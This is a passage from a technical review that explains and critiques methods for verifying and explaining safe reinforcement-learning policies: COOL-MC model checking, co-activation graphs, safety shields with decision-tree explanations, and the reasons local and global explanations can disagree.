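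Gross suggests that the pending order had no effect because the policy had learned not to rely on it. A simpler possible explanation is that the policy chooses an action before that day's order exists, so this input may always be zero at that point.

A lack of change can also mean that two inputs carry the same information. If a robot has two edge sensors, removing just one might not make it any less safe, while removing both might make it fall every time.

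One can also give the policy a false value for an input instead of removing it. In the bridge study, the policy earned a reward for each year in which all the bridges stood, minus the cost of maintenance. The study tested whether the policy neglected the bridges towards the end, because a failure after the final year would not reduce its reward. Making the policy act as if it were always in the last four years raised the failure probability from 3.55% to 7.5%, while pretending that it was in an earlier four-year period apparently made no difference. This explanation is convincing because it traces the risk to an incentive that the designers can change.

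### Labels and replaced actions

COOL-MC can also label each state with the action the policy takes there, or with the input that matters most. It finds that input by shuffling the values of one input at a time across states and seeing which shuffle changes the action most often. Queries can then refer to the labels. For the robot, one could ask

$$P_{=?}\big(\neg\textit{forward}\;\,\mathcal U\;\,\textit{fall}\big),$$

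which is the probability that the robot falls without having stepped forward first. The answer is 0, so every fall follows that step. But every fall also follows the choice of the short route at J. The labels show what comes before a violation and leave open which decision to change.

Gross proposes using labels this way to find out whether the policy orders too little in the steps before a stockout. The study instead reports how long it takes on average for each order size or important input to first appear in any run. Seven of the 31 order sizes never appear, or six according to the paper's discussion. An order of 19 units first appears after about 400 million steps, or more than 500,000 years, so no practical sample of runs would reveal it. However, these waiting times don't link any order size to a stockout.

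Replacing an action comes closer to identifying a cause. COOL-MC replaces a given action wherever the policy picks it, then rebuilds the chain and checks it again. Gross and Spieker's earlier method for the cleaning robot was similar and used a language model to propose the replacements.

If the robot always turned back at E instead of stepping forward, it would never fall, but it would walk between J and E forever. So one has to check whether the robot finishes its task as well as whether it falls.

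Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The policy had ordered 14 units in 11.8% of the states in the chain, but the risks barely moved:

| | Original policy | 14 replaced by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockout | 2.90% | 2.87% |
| Full inventory | 1.05% | 1.03% |

Gross infers that the policy orders 14 units only when the bank already has enough stock. But orders of 14 might be rare in practice, even though the policy places them in 11.8% of states, because the chain includes states that the bank would reach less than once in a thousand years. The policy can also make up for a small order the next day, which would help to explain why smaller orders did not raise the stockout risk. Computing how many orders of 14 the bank places in 100 days would show how much of the result comes from rarity.

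### Neurons that are active together

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) examines activity inside the network, whereas pruning and replacement consider only its inputs and outputs. The method uses the model checker to collect the states relevant to a property, runs the network on each of them and records how active every neuron is. It then computes the correlation $W_{ij}$ between the activity of each pair of neurons $i$ and $j$ across those states. The result is a graph with neurons as nodes and correlations as edge weights.

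They rank the neurons with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. A neuron scores highly if it has strong links to other neurons that score highly:

$$PR(i)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{j}\frac{W_{ij}}{\sum_k W_{jk}}\,PR(j).$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons and $d$ is usually 0.85. Another algorithm, Louvain, divides the graph into clusters whose members are more strongly linked to each other than to the rest. Modularity, a score of at most 1, measures how clear the division is.

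Most of their experiments used a taxi that had to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They compared the states relevant to finishing one job with those relevant to finishing two. They then split the two-job states into critical ones, where the best and worst action values differ by at least 100, and the rest.

| States | Number | Top neuron | Top inputs | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
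| One job | 12 | Layer 1 | Fuel, destination, jobs done | 0.29 |
| Two jobs | 206 | Layer 3 | Destination, jobs done | 0.25 |
| Two jobs, critical | 22 | Layer 4 | Destination, passenger on board | 0.25 |
| Two jobs, not critical | 184 | Layer 3 | Destination, taxi's position | 0.23 |

The clusters for one and two jobs overlapped by about 97%, and those for critical and other states by about 93%. For the cleaning robot, Gross and Spieker also compared the states relevant to running out of energy with those relevant to changing rooms wrongly. The clusters overlapped by 95%, and the ranking of the inputs was the same.

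### Is there a gap between local and global?

The term "semi-global" comes from Gross and Spieker, who use it for their co-activation graphs. They write that, to their knowledge, no existing method explained a policy's safety within particular regions of its environment.

The category is useful, but the two-job states are a poor example of it. The episode ends when the taxi finishes its jobs or runs out of fuel, so almost every state the taxi can reach probably affects whether it finishes them. An explanation over all of those states is global. The 22 critical states are a better example. Finishing a job is also more a goal of the task than a safety constraint, although the taxi must avoid running out of fuel to achieve it.

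The gap was also smaller than they suggest. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes methods, the earliest from 2020, that compute the region of inputs in which a network picks an unsafe action. An exact method took 6,352 seconds on one benchmark, while an approximate one found about 90% of the region in 0.3 seconds. Co-activation graphs add a description of what the network does in the chosen states, so they fill only part of the gap.

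The bridge study has a simpler semi-global analysis that may be more helpful to an engineer. It uses only the states in which one bridge is in poor condition and the other two are in better condition, and measures how strongly each input affects the policy's output. When bridge 3 was the one in poor condition, its condition ranked sixth of the seven inputs. This suggests that the policy gives too little weight to bridge 3's condition, which an engineer could test by changing that bridge's rating and checking the policy again.

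It is doubtful that correlated neurons explain a safe decision at all. If ten neurons in the robot's network all carry the same signal from an edge sensor, they correlate strongly with one another and get high scores, although the robot could lose any one of them without harm. But a single neuron that makes the robot turn back might correlate with little else and get a low score. If that neuron were equally active in all the selected states, its correlations would be undefined.

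The one-job result has this problem because the destination, though among the top-ranked inputs, is the same throughout the first job. It can vary only in the 12 states after the taxi delivers the passenger, and it may not vary there either. Its rank therefore can't show that the taxi used it to choose a route.

To check the method, Gross and Spieker removed the highest-ranked inputs. The probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, and the probability of finishing one fell to 0. They take this to confirm that the method finds the relevant neurons, but they don't report what happens when the same number of low-ranked inputs is removed, which might have lowered the probabilities as much. They also didn't test any hidden neurons, although the method's contribution is to cover them. They interpret the 0.25 as the taxi choosing one of four destinations at random. But the policy is deterministic,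 so the taxi more likely drives to the same place every time, which is the correct destination for a quarter of the passengers.

The large overlaps point to another weakness. If two different violations produce nearly the same clusters and the same ranking of inputs, the graph probably reflects how the network works in general. Explaining a violation would require comparing states that lead to it with similar states that don't, then switching off the neurons whose activity differs and checking the policy again. Gross and Spieker's existing pruning method could be used for the last step.

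### What the checker needs

The most basic requirement is a correct model. If the robot's model contains only dry floors, the checker will report a 10% risk of falling even if the robot works in a building with wet floors. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, which is often not the case for real systems.

The models in the case studies come from different sources. The platelet model uses demand figures from one Dutch region. The bridge model's probabilities are largely invented, so its 3.55% is not evidence about real bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model of intensive care derived from about 17,000 patient records.

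Small simplifications matter most for small probabilities. The platelet model excludes demand above 20 units a day. On Wednesdays, the busiest day, such demand would otherwise occur about once in 10,000 weeks. Excluding it hardly affects a risk of 2.9%, but makes the lowest achievable stockout risk, about three in ten billion, hard to take literally.

The chain also has to fit in the computer's memory. Following only the policy's actions removed more than 99% of the states in the platelet model, but the reduction can be much smaller. In a task with two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, Gross and colleagues only reduced the number of states from 1,077,628 to 1,000,000. However, they cut the number of transitions by three quarters, which let Storm finish on a laptop when it could not handle the full model. On a 12 × 12 grid, with almost 3 million states and 89 million transitions, the check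 failed. COOL-MC also requires discrete states and actions, so a steering angle has to become a list of fixed positions.

Policies that choose at random need extra care. The original tool checked only the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action and weight it by its probability:

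$$P(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

For a policy that plays a wall-climbing game, the probability of an eventual collision was 0 with the old method and 1 with the new one. The query had no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step can make an eventual collision certain. The new method gave the correct answer but took 1,313 seconds, compared with 146 for the old one. The platelet policy was trained with PPO, an algorithm that normally produces policies that choose actions at random, but the study treats it as deterministic. The 2.9% figure therefore applies only if the blood bank always follows the policy's first choice.

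Finally, the action must depend only on the current state. A policy with memory can act differently in the same state depending on what it has seen before, so the checker would have to treat each combination of state and memory as a separate state. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem for recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from step to step, and for Transformers, the type of network behind language-model agents. Methods that approximate a recurrent network's memory can also include hidden states that no real history would produce. The checker may then report a violation that the agent could never commit, and an engineer could waste time explaining it.

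## Explaining why a shield blocks an action

A model checker can measure how often a finished policy violates its constraint. Engineers can use much the same calculation to prevent violations by building a shield that blocks an unsafe action just before the agent takes it. Someone who sees the robot turn back at E will want to know what was wrong with stepping forward. The shield is little help, because it is usually a large table that lists the allowed actions for each state without giving reasons.

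### How a shield decides what to block

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Both can work during and after training.

To compute a shield, one needs a model of the environment, a safety property, a horizon $h$ and a risk threshold $\epsilon$. The horizon is the number of steps to look ahead. The model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the address to which a drone is delivering a package. Standard constructions turn a property about whole runs into a set of unsafe states. The minimal risk of a state, $R_h(s)$, and of an action, $R_h(s,a)$, are then

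$$R_h(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,}\\ 0 & \text{if } h=0 \text{ and } s \text{ is not,}\\ \min_a R_h(s,a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

$$R_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R_{h-1}(s').$$

The calculation starts with a horizon of zero and adds one step at a time. It differs from the model checker's formula for a fixed policy only in taking the minimum over actions, which assumes that the agent always takes the safest action from then on. The shield allows an action if its minimal risk is at most $\epsilon$.

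The robot's only action with a minimal risk above zero is "forward" at E, where that risk is 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 therefore blocks only that action, whereas xSRL's learned shield would block the short route earlier, at J.

The horizon matters when an action leads into a trap. Suppose the robot could not turn back at E. The short route would then have a risk of 0 with a horizon of one step and 0.1 with any longer horizon, because the robot could fall only on the second step. But a very long horizon can make the shield too strict, because small risks at each step add up. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

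The threshold affects what the agent learns. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings in a wind that could push it off course. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest path. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way around and earned less reward.

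But a threshold on each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. In another of their examples, an agent takes four steps and is allowed at most a 10% chance of a violation. At each step it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% risk. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose only harmless actions afterwards. An agent that always takes the risky action has a $1-0.9^4\approx 34\%$ chance of a violation. Someone who asked about any one step would correctly learn that its risk was within the limit, but not why the run was so dangerous. A shield could instead count the risks the agent has already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues note that such methods are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious.

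### Four classes of state

Rieder and colleagues begin their explanation by sorting states according to how many of the available actions are safe:

| Class | Actions within the risk threshold | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All | Every action |
| Critical | Some | The actions within the threshold |
| Dangerous | None, but no violation has happened yet | Only the safest action |
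| Unsafe | A violation has already happened | Nothing |

Other shields handle dangerous states differently, for example by making a car brake or a drone land.

With a threshold of 0.05, J is safe and E is critical. If the robot could not turn back at E, then E would be dangerous and J critical, because only the long route would be acceptable. With a threshold of 0.15, E counts as safe, and a robot taking the short route would fall in one run out of ten without the shield ever blocking an action.

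Calling J safe can be misleading. If an engineer adds the shield to the short-route policy after training, the robot walks back and forth between J and E and never reaches the goal.

A robot that trains with the shield does better. Going to E and back loses 2 and gains nothing, so trying the short route first is worth 3, and the robot learns to take the long route, which is worth 5. The shield causes this choice even though it blocks nothing at J. An engineer who looked up J to find out why the robot takes the long route would find a safe state with no restrictions. The classes show where the shield intervenes, but an intervention can change decisions made several steps earlier.

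### From the whole shield to one blocked action

Rieder and colleagues then explain the shield with up to three trees. The first two are decision trees, in which each inner node tests the state, for example by comparing the distance to an obstacle with a fixed number. The outcomes of these tests lead to an end point, called a leaf, that holds the result.

Rieder and colleagues build the Level 1 tree in advance. It assigns every state in the model to one of the four classes and never misclassifies a state. It is a global explanation of the shield, not of the agent's policy.

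A Level 2 tree shows which actions the shield allows in a critical state, or which action is safest in a dangerous one. The software builds the tree when a user asks about the current state, so its use is local, although it covers all the states that share a leaf of the Level 1 tree.

Level 3 is an execution tree, which shows how one blocked action could lead to a violation even if the agent always took the safest action afterwards. An algorithm collects the most probable paths to a violation until their combined probability reaches the threshold, and it merges paths that begin the same way.

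In Rieder and colleagues' introductory example, a car is 4 metres from an object and the user asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed. The Level 1 tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The Level 2 tree shows that braking is the only safe action at distances below 5 metres. The execution tree shows that keeping its speed would bring the car so close that even braking could not prevent a collision.

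The robot's trees would be very small. Level 1 would need to test only whether the robot has fallen and whether it is at the edge. Level 2 would show that "back" is the only allowed action at E. Level 3 would contain one path, over the edge, with a probability of 0.1.

The published formula for Level 3 has a small flaw. It makes the agent repeat the blocked action whenever it returns to the current state. If "forward" sometimes left the robot at E, the tree could include a path on which the robot takes "forward" twice, even though the safest second action is to turn back, and so could overstate the danger. Implementations should apply the blocked action only to the first step.

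### Frozen lakes, highways and aircraft

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes, and each move has a 5% chance of sending it in a different direction. The shield used a threshold of 0.075 and no time limit. The trees could use the agent's coordinates, the distance to the nearest hole and the distance to a hole in each of the four directions.

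In one example, the shield blocks a move north, and the execution tree shows paths to a hole with a combined probability of 0.08. This is enough to justify the block, but the full risk may be higher, because the algorithm stops collecting paths once it reaches the threshold. The tree also doesn't show the risk of the other moves. If the safest move had a risk of 0.07, the agent would gain little from the block, and the user couldn't see this from the tree.

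The experiments also used random lakes from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 cells, ten of each size, with holes in about 15% of the cells. Computing the shield took 15.4 seconds on average for the largest lakes, and learning a tree took about 2 seconds at any size. The trees stayed small when holes covered 4% of the grid but were larger at 20%. Critical states are harder to separate from dangerous ones when so many holes are close together.

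In the highway task, a car has to keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles, and the shield allows no risk. The road has two or three lanes, and the car's speed is either fixed or adjustable. In the third task, an aircraft has to stay near the centreline of a taxiway with a heading error of no more than 20 degrees. The paper gives the greatest allowed distance from the centreline as 0.8 metres in one place and 80 decimetres (8 metres) in another. Eight metres fits the rest of the model better. In the slippery version, each turn has a 10% chance of being twice as sharp as intended.

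The sizes for these two tasks were as follows. The trees are measured in nodes, and the Level 2 figures are averages.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, adjustable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, adjustable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
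| Aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft, slippery | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The paper's appendix gives different sizes for the largest highway task: just under 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of 36 for Level 2. By either count, a user would see about a hundred nodes instead of a table with 232,216 entries.

Rieder and colleagues emphasise that their trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield. This is true in the largest task, but most of the reduction comes from using a decision tree rather than from splitting it into levels. A single tree reduces the shield's 232,216 entries to 555 nodes, and splitting it makes what the user sees about five times smaller again. In three of the six tasks, the two levels together have slightly more nodes than the single tree.

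Some Level 2 trees are also much larger than the average. In the two-lane task with adjustable speed, one has 81 nodes and the others are small. An average of 33 means there must be at least three trees, with about 99 nodes in total. Level 1 adds nine more, which brings the total to about 108, close to the single tree's 113. Splitting the tree therefore lets the user look at less at once, but it doesn't make the shield's rules much simpler.

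### Does a smaller tree explain more?

Rieder and colleagues use tree size as their measure of explainability and leave a user study to future work. A tree with 57 nodes is surely easier to read than a table with 232,216 entries, but the experiments don't test whether a reader could use it to predict which actions will be blocked or to find a fault in the shield.

Properties of a tree other than its size could also matter. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) used a survey of readers to study the number of leaves, the depth of the tree, the number of branches at each node, the way the tree is drawn, and how deep into the tree a reader has to go to answer a question. By this last measure, a large tree may be easy to use if the relevant path is short.

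A bad explanation can even score well when judged by its number of nodes. Users can supply their own tests, and a complicated test counts as one node, just like a simple one. In the highway task, one test uses the distance that would remain before the safety limit if the car accelerated, or a fixed value of 100 if the other vehicle is not in the same lane. This quantity is useful, but a passenger would need an explanation of it. In the extreme case, a user could supply the test "is this state critical?" and get a tiny tree that explains nothing.

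Designing good tests may also require an expert. In the largest highway task, much of the tree covers cases where the car can move to the rightmost lane and then either brake in time or move back. Rieder and colleagues write that one more test for these cases would shrink the tree drastically, but devising it requires more detailed knowledge of driving. They hope to automate this work. Until then, a tree's size partly depends on how much effort someone puts into choosing the tests.

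Like a model checker's results, the trees are only as accurate as the model. In the largest highway task, the car crashed a few times during training despite a shield set to allow no risk, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the model. If the shield permitted the actions that led to these crashes, the trees would wrongly show them as safe, because the trees and the shield come from the same calculation. An investigator would then get a wrong explanation in the cases that most need one. For the aircraft, there is no training evidence for or against the model's accuracy, because the simulator was closed-source and Rieder and colleagues could build the shield and its trees but couldn't train an agent.

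Even with a perfect model, the trees explain only why the shield blocked an action, not why the agent chose it. An engineer deciding whether to give the robot a new sensor or a new reward would still need one of the methods that examine the agent.

It may be unclear whether the agent would have chosen the blocked action. A post-shield can record each action it replaces. With a pre-shield, the agent chooses only from the allowed actions, so nobody sees what it would otherwise have done. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) therefore counts a pre-shield as interfering only when the agent, without restrictions, would have taken a forbidden action. One could check this by querying the policy without the shield. But if the agent trained with the shield, it has never tried the blocked actions, so how it ranks them may mean little.

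### Smaller trees, rules and advice

Some researchers shrink shields without trying to explain them. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) replaces tables with decision trees one to two orders of magnitude smaller, partly because large tables are hard to store on embedded devices. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) divides a continuous state space into a grid and merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. The resulting decision tree allows exactly the same actions as the original shield.

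A tree can be smaller still if it gives up this exact match. In *dtControl2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) build much smaller trees for policies by accepting a limited loss of performance. They warn that missing a single crucial case can make a tree represent an incorrect policy, so their tool guarantees a bound on the loss. Some policies allow several actions in a state, as shields do. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) describes a technique that simplifies the trees for such policies by dropping some of the allowed actions.

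Dropping actions cannot make a forbidden action look safe, but if the original shield stays in use, the smaller tree will show some allowed actions as blocked. If the tree replaces the shield, the explanation is accurate but the agent has fewer choices. For the robot, a simplified tree might keep only the short route at J and "back" at E. Both actions are safe, but the robot would never reach the goal.

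Explanations can refer to rules instead of risks. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) uses a logic program to count how many rules each available action would break. The agent may choose only from the actions that break the fewest. If several actions tie, the program can compare the values behind the rules, such as safety and duty.

They demonstrated the method with a simulated taxi in a hurricane. The passenger asks to go east to a hotel, but the taxi drives west. The explanation is that a hurricane counts as an emergency, the taxi must head for safety in an emergency, and safety takes priority over the duty to deliver the passenger. It also shows which rules each direction would break. This answers "why west rather than east?" more directly than Rieder and colleagues' trees, which would show only whether each direction is allowed.

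However, the program considers only the rules that an action breaks immediately. It has no counterpart to the minimal risk, so it can't explain that an action is forbidden because it may lead to a violation ten steps later. Neufeld and van Berkel plan to add explanations that cover time. They tested only the taxi and ran no user study. In 100 episodes with the program, the taxi never drove away from safety during an emergency. Without the program, it did so about seven times per episode. But the share of passengers who reached their destination fell from 98% to 55%, partly because the taxi spent so long waiting in safe places. To create a conflict for the example explanation, they removed a rule that lets safety override the destination, so the explanation and the test results come from slightly different sets of rules.

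Sometimes the agent itself needs the explanation. *MENTOR* (2026) studies shields for language-model agents that use software tools, such as a flight search. The most common failure of the other shields was stalling, in which the agent repeats a blocked request or tries other blocked requests until it runs out of attempts. One of these shields gave a reason for each block but kept no record of earlier blocks, so agents often repeated the same request and received the same reason. *MENTOR* instead suggests a specific request that the shield would allow, either a corrected version of the blocked one or a step that has to come first.

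The short-route robot stalls in a similar way. Its Level 2 tree shows that "back" is allowed, but going back only returns the robot to J. It needs advice at J to reach the goal, but it gets no explanation there because the shield doesn't block any actions.

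## Why local and global explanations of the same agent can disagree

Two explanations of the short-route robot can disagree about whether it is in danger at J. The decision tree of Rieder and colleagues would classify J as safe, while the graph of Shefin and colleagues would show a 10% risk of a fall there. Both are correct. Accurate explanations of one agent can conflict for at least four reasons, and each reason calls for a different response.

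### Small risks that add up

As an illustration, suppose an agent takes 100 steps per run and each step has a 1% chance of a violation, whatever happened before. A harmless action is always available, so the minimal risk of each chosen action is also 1%. Every action passes a limit of 1%, but the probability of a violation during the run is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

To keep the whole run below 1%, the designers would have to limit each step to about 0.01%.

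Some local explanations would reveal the problem. For example, policy risk without a discount would be 63% at the start, because it includes all the later steps. With the discount of 0.65 that Thananjeyan and colleagues used for navigation, it would be only about 2.8%. No single step stands out, because even the first step, which is the most harmful, accounts for less than 2% of the violations.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, found a large gap of this kind in a simulated power-management task. Their agent tried to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out, and it violated the safety requirement with probability 0.479. A shield that evaluated each action separately allowed nearly all of the agent's actions and left that probability unchanged. They also built a shield from recorded decisions, adding a decision only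 if the worst policy the shield would then permit kept the violation probability within a set limit. With a limit of 5%, this shield allowed about 85% of the agent's actions and kept the violation probability at 5%. *Towards Responsible AI* gives an example in which the probability of a safe run can be made arbitrarily low, however strict the limit on each decision.

A single decision sometimes doesn't contain enough information to judge the policy. Suppose chance sends an agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on violations is 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action only in the left room meets the limit, but one that chooses it in both rooms fails in every run. The two policies behave identically in the left room, so an explanation of that decision can't show which policy is acceptable. Heck and colleagues use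 an example like this to prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always make every policy safe while leaving every safe policy unchanged.

### Averages that hide a dangerous state

A graph can hide a danger that a local explanation would show clearly. To illustrate, take a node with 20 states, of which one has a risk of 0.9 and the others have none. The node's average is

$$\frac{0.9+19\times 0}{20}=0.045,$$

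which passes a threshold of 0.05. A node whose 20 states all had a risk of 0.045 would look the same, although it would need a general repair instead of a repair in one place.

The average also depends on how the software counts states. If it counts each distinct state once, the average stays at 0.045 even if half of the agent's visits to the node are to the dangerous state. Weighting the states by visits would give 0.45.

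Policy risk offers some protection, because states that lead to a dangerous state also count as risky. The example therefore works only if the other 19 states don't lead to the dangerous one, as with similar-looking ledges in different parts of a building. Minimal risk carries over to earlier states much less, because a state with a safe way out has no minimal risk even if the agent never takes that way out.

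Showing the highest risk in each node as well as the average would reveal the 0.9. But when the risks come from a learned critic, the highest value is also the most likely to be wrong, so an engineer should check it by running the agent from that state.

### Different assumptions about the future

The conflict over J arises because policy risk assumes that the robot will keep to its own policy, whereas minimal risk assumes the safest actions. With a threshold of 0.05, the first flags both J and E, and the second flags only "forward" at E. To see what each answer is good for, one can change the robot's decisions and work out the results:

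| Change to the robot | Runs with a fall | Runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| "Back" on the first visit to E only | 10% | 90% |
| "Back" on every visit to E | 0% | 0% |
| Long route at J | 0% | 100% |

Minimal risk correctly identifies the step on which the robot falls, but the only successful repair in the table is at J. An explanation that gives a risk without the assumption behind it can therefore lead an engineer to try to repair the wrong step.

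### Equal violation rates with different causes

Two agents can also have the same global explanation and need different repairs. For example, E could have a guard rail. When the rail is up, robots can't fall, and the short route is worth 8. Two robots work in a building where the rail is always down. Both take the short route and fall in 10% of their runs.

One of them, the lamp robot, was trained with a fall penalty of 30, so with the rail down, the short route is worth 4 to it and the long route is worth 5. But during training a green lamp was lit exactly when the rail was up, and the robot learned to look at the lamp instead of the rail. In the new building, the lamp is always lit.

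The other robot, the risk-taking one, has no lamp sensor and sees the rail correctly. It trained without a fall penalty, so it values the short route at 7 even when the rail is down.

A graph of their runs would show the same route, the same risk and the same number of falls. The repairs have opposite effects:

| Repair | Lamp robot's falls | Risk-taking robot's falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
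| Repeat the training with a fall penalty of 60 | 10% | 0% |
| Repeat the training with lamp and rail varied independently | 0% | 10% |

The higher penalty doesn't help the lamp robot because that robot never falls in training when the lamp is lit. Better training data don't help the risk-taking robot because it has already learned about the danger.

The two robots' actions are indistinguishable on ordinary runs in the new building, because neither the lamp nor the rail ever changes there. Switching off the lamp would reveal the difference, because only the lamp robot would then take the long route. Their value estimates would give another clue. The lamp robot estimates that the short route will earn 8, but it earns 4 on average after penalties. The risk-taking robot estimates 7 and earns 7. A gap between estimated and actual reward shows that the agent is wrong about something, but doesn't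 identify the mistake.

*STACHE* (2025) explains a decision by identifying the smallest change to the state that would alter the agent's action, along with the set of nearby states in which the action stays the same. At J, the smallest change for the lamp robot would be to switch off the lamp, while no change to the lamp or rail would alter the risk-taking robot's choice. But *STACHE* explains one decision at a time, so someone first has to choose the right state.

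### Choosing states and testing them

In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) automated the choice of which states to test. They look for causal confusion, in which an agent relies on a correlation that held in training but may not hold elsewhere. They call their method a hybrid because it tests individual decisions but finds the states by itself.

ReCCoVER selects states with a higher value than any state the agent can reach in one step. These are typically the states just before a reward. In each one, it changes one input at a time and keeps the changed state only if the agent has rarely seen it. The novelty score is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state recorded $n$ times and 1 for a state never recorded. The score must exceed 0.9, so only states recorded at most once remain.

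An agent may fail after such a change because the change made the task impossible. To check this, Gajcin and Dusparic train a second network that learns a separate policy for each of several subsets of the inputs. If the original policy fails from the changed state and one of these policies does much better, the task was possible, and they conclude that the original policy relied on a misleading correlation.

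The researchers tested ReCCoVER on two agents that they had deliberately trained to use unreliable inputs. The first agent drove a taxi, and a description of each passenger usually indicated the destination. The researchers randomized the destination input during training, so the agent learned to rely on the description. In a traffic task, they randomized the colour of the traffic light, so the second agent learned to copy the vehicle in front. They then retrained both agents to use the inputs that ReCCoVER suggested.

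| Task | States tested | Changed versions per state | States flagged | Flagged after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 16 | 8.8 on average | 4 | 0 |
| Traffic | 2 | 14 on average | 1 | 0 |

In the taxi task, ReCCoVER flagged the four states where the taxi was about to drop off a passenger. In the traffic task, it flagged the red light, where the agent drove on if the vehicle in front did.

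These results show that the method can find a fault its designers planted, but not how often it would find an unknown one. Gajcin and Dusparic, who present the work as exploratory, considered only 4 of the 32 possible subsets of inputs for the taxi and 3 of 64 for the traffic agent. A person also had to decide from the flagged cases where the agent should use different inputs. It is less certain that retraining worked in the traffic task, because they retrained that agent with vehicles that sometimes ran red lights, which alone could have improved it, and ReCCoVER then selected only one state to test instead of two.

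For safety, the bigger problem is that ReCCoVER selects states by value. In training, with the rail up, E is worth 9 to the lamp robot and J is worth 8, so ReCCoVER would test E and skip J. At E with the rail down, even a robot that reads the rail correctly would step forward, because stepping forward is worth 5 and turning back is worth 4. The test at E would therefore find no confusion, although all of the robot's falls happen because the lamp misleads it at J.

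### Averaging explanations over many states

Another way to connect the two levels is to compute local attributions in many states and average them. Beechey and colleagues prove that the most obvious version fails, because weighting the Shapley values by how often the agent visits each state gives every input an average of exactly zero. This holds for explanations of action probabilities and return estimates, and the same reasoning applies to risk estimates.

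The earlier wet-floor example illustrates why. Its four combinations of place and surface are equally common, and the shares of the risk of stepping forward are:

| State | Share of place | Share of surface |
|---|---|---|
| E, wet | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| E, dry | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Open floor, wet | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Open floor, dry | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Each share measures a departure from the average risk, and these departures cancel. Restricting the surface to E would not fix this, because its shares there are 0.19 and −0.19. A semi-global explanation can therefore miss a cause even when it covers the right states.

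Averaging the absolute values prevents the cancellation but still hides rare dangers. Suppose one visited state in 1,000 has a risk of 0.9, the rest have none, and a single input identifies the dangerous state. That input's average absolute share is about 0.002. Another input that shifts the risk estimate by a harmless 0.01 in every state would rank higher, with an average about five times as large.

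The average has to give more weight to the states where violations arise. In the wet-floor example, if the robot always steps forward, six of every seven falls happen on a wet floor. Weighting the shares by the number of falls gives 0.22 for place and 0.13 for surface, so both causes still appear in the average. Beechey and colleagues note that other weightings could be informative but leave them to future work. They also show that explanations of the return an agent actually earns need not average to zero, but consider it unclear whether those averages are useful.

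Averaging is unnecessary if each state is labeled with its most important input, as Gross proposes for COOL-MC. A rare state keeps its label, and the model checker computes the state's exact probability. But the labels come from shuffling inputs across states, which changes nothing for a lamp that is always lit, so the lamp would never rank highly. To measure its importance, the states used for shuffling would have to include some with the lamp off.

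### What a joint explanation has to report

An explanation that resolves all four kinds of disagreement needs the violation rate, the states that contribute most to it, and a tested cause in those states. The rate, for a stated length of run, exposes accumulated risk. Heck and colleagues provide a quantity from which one can derive the contributions. They call it incurred risk, and it measures how far the minimal risk of the agent's choice exceeds the lowest minimal risk available in that state. If every run ends, averaging this excess over all runs gives

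$$\Pr_\pi(\text{violation})=R(s_0)+\sum_s N_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\big[R(s,a)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the minimal risk, $s_0$ is the starting state and $N_\pi(s)$ is the average number of visits to $s$ per run. The term $R(s_0)$ is the risk that no policy could avoid. Each term in the outer sum is one state's contribution.

A node's contribution is the sum of its states' contributions, so harmless states don't lower it. If the agent visits the state with a risk of 0.9 once in 50 runs and could have avoided that risk there, the state adds 0.018 to the violation rate, however many safe states share its node. For the agent with a 1% hazard at every step, the list would correctly show many small contributions and no single place to repair.

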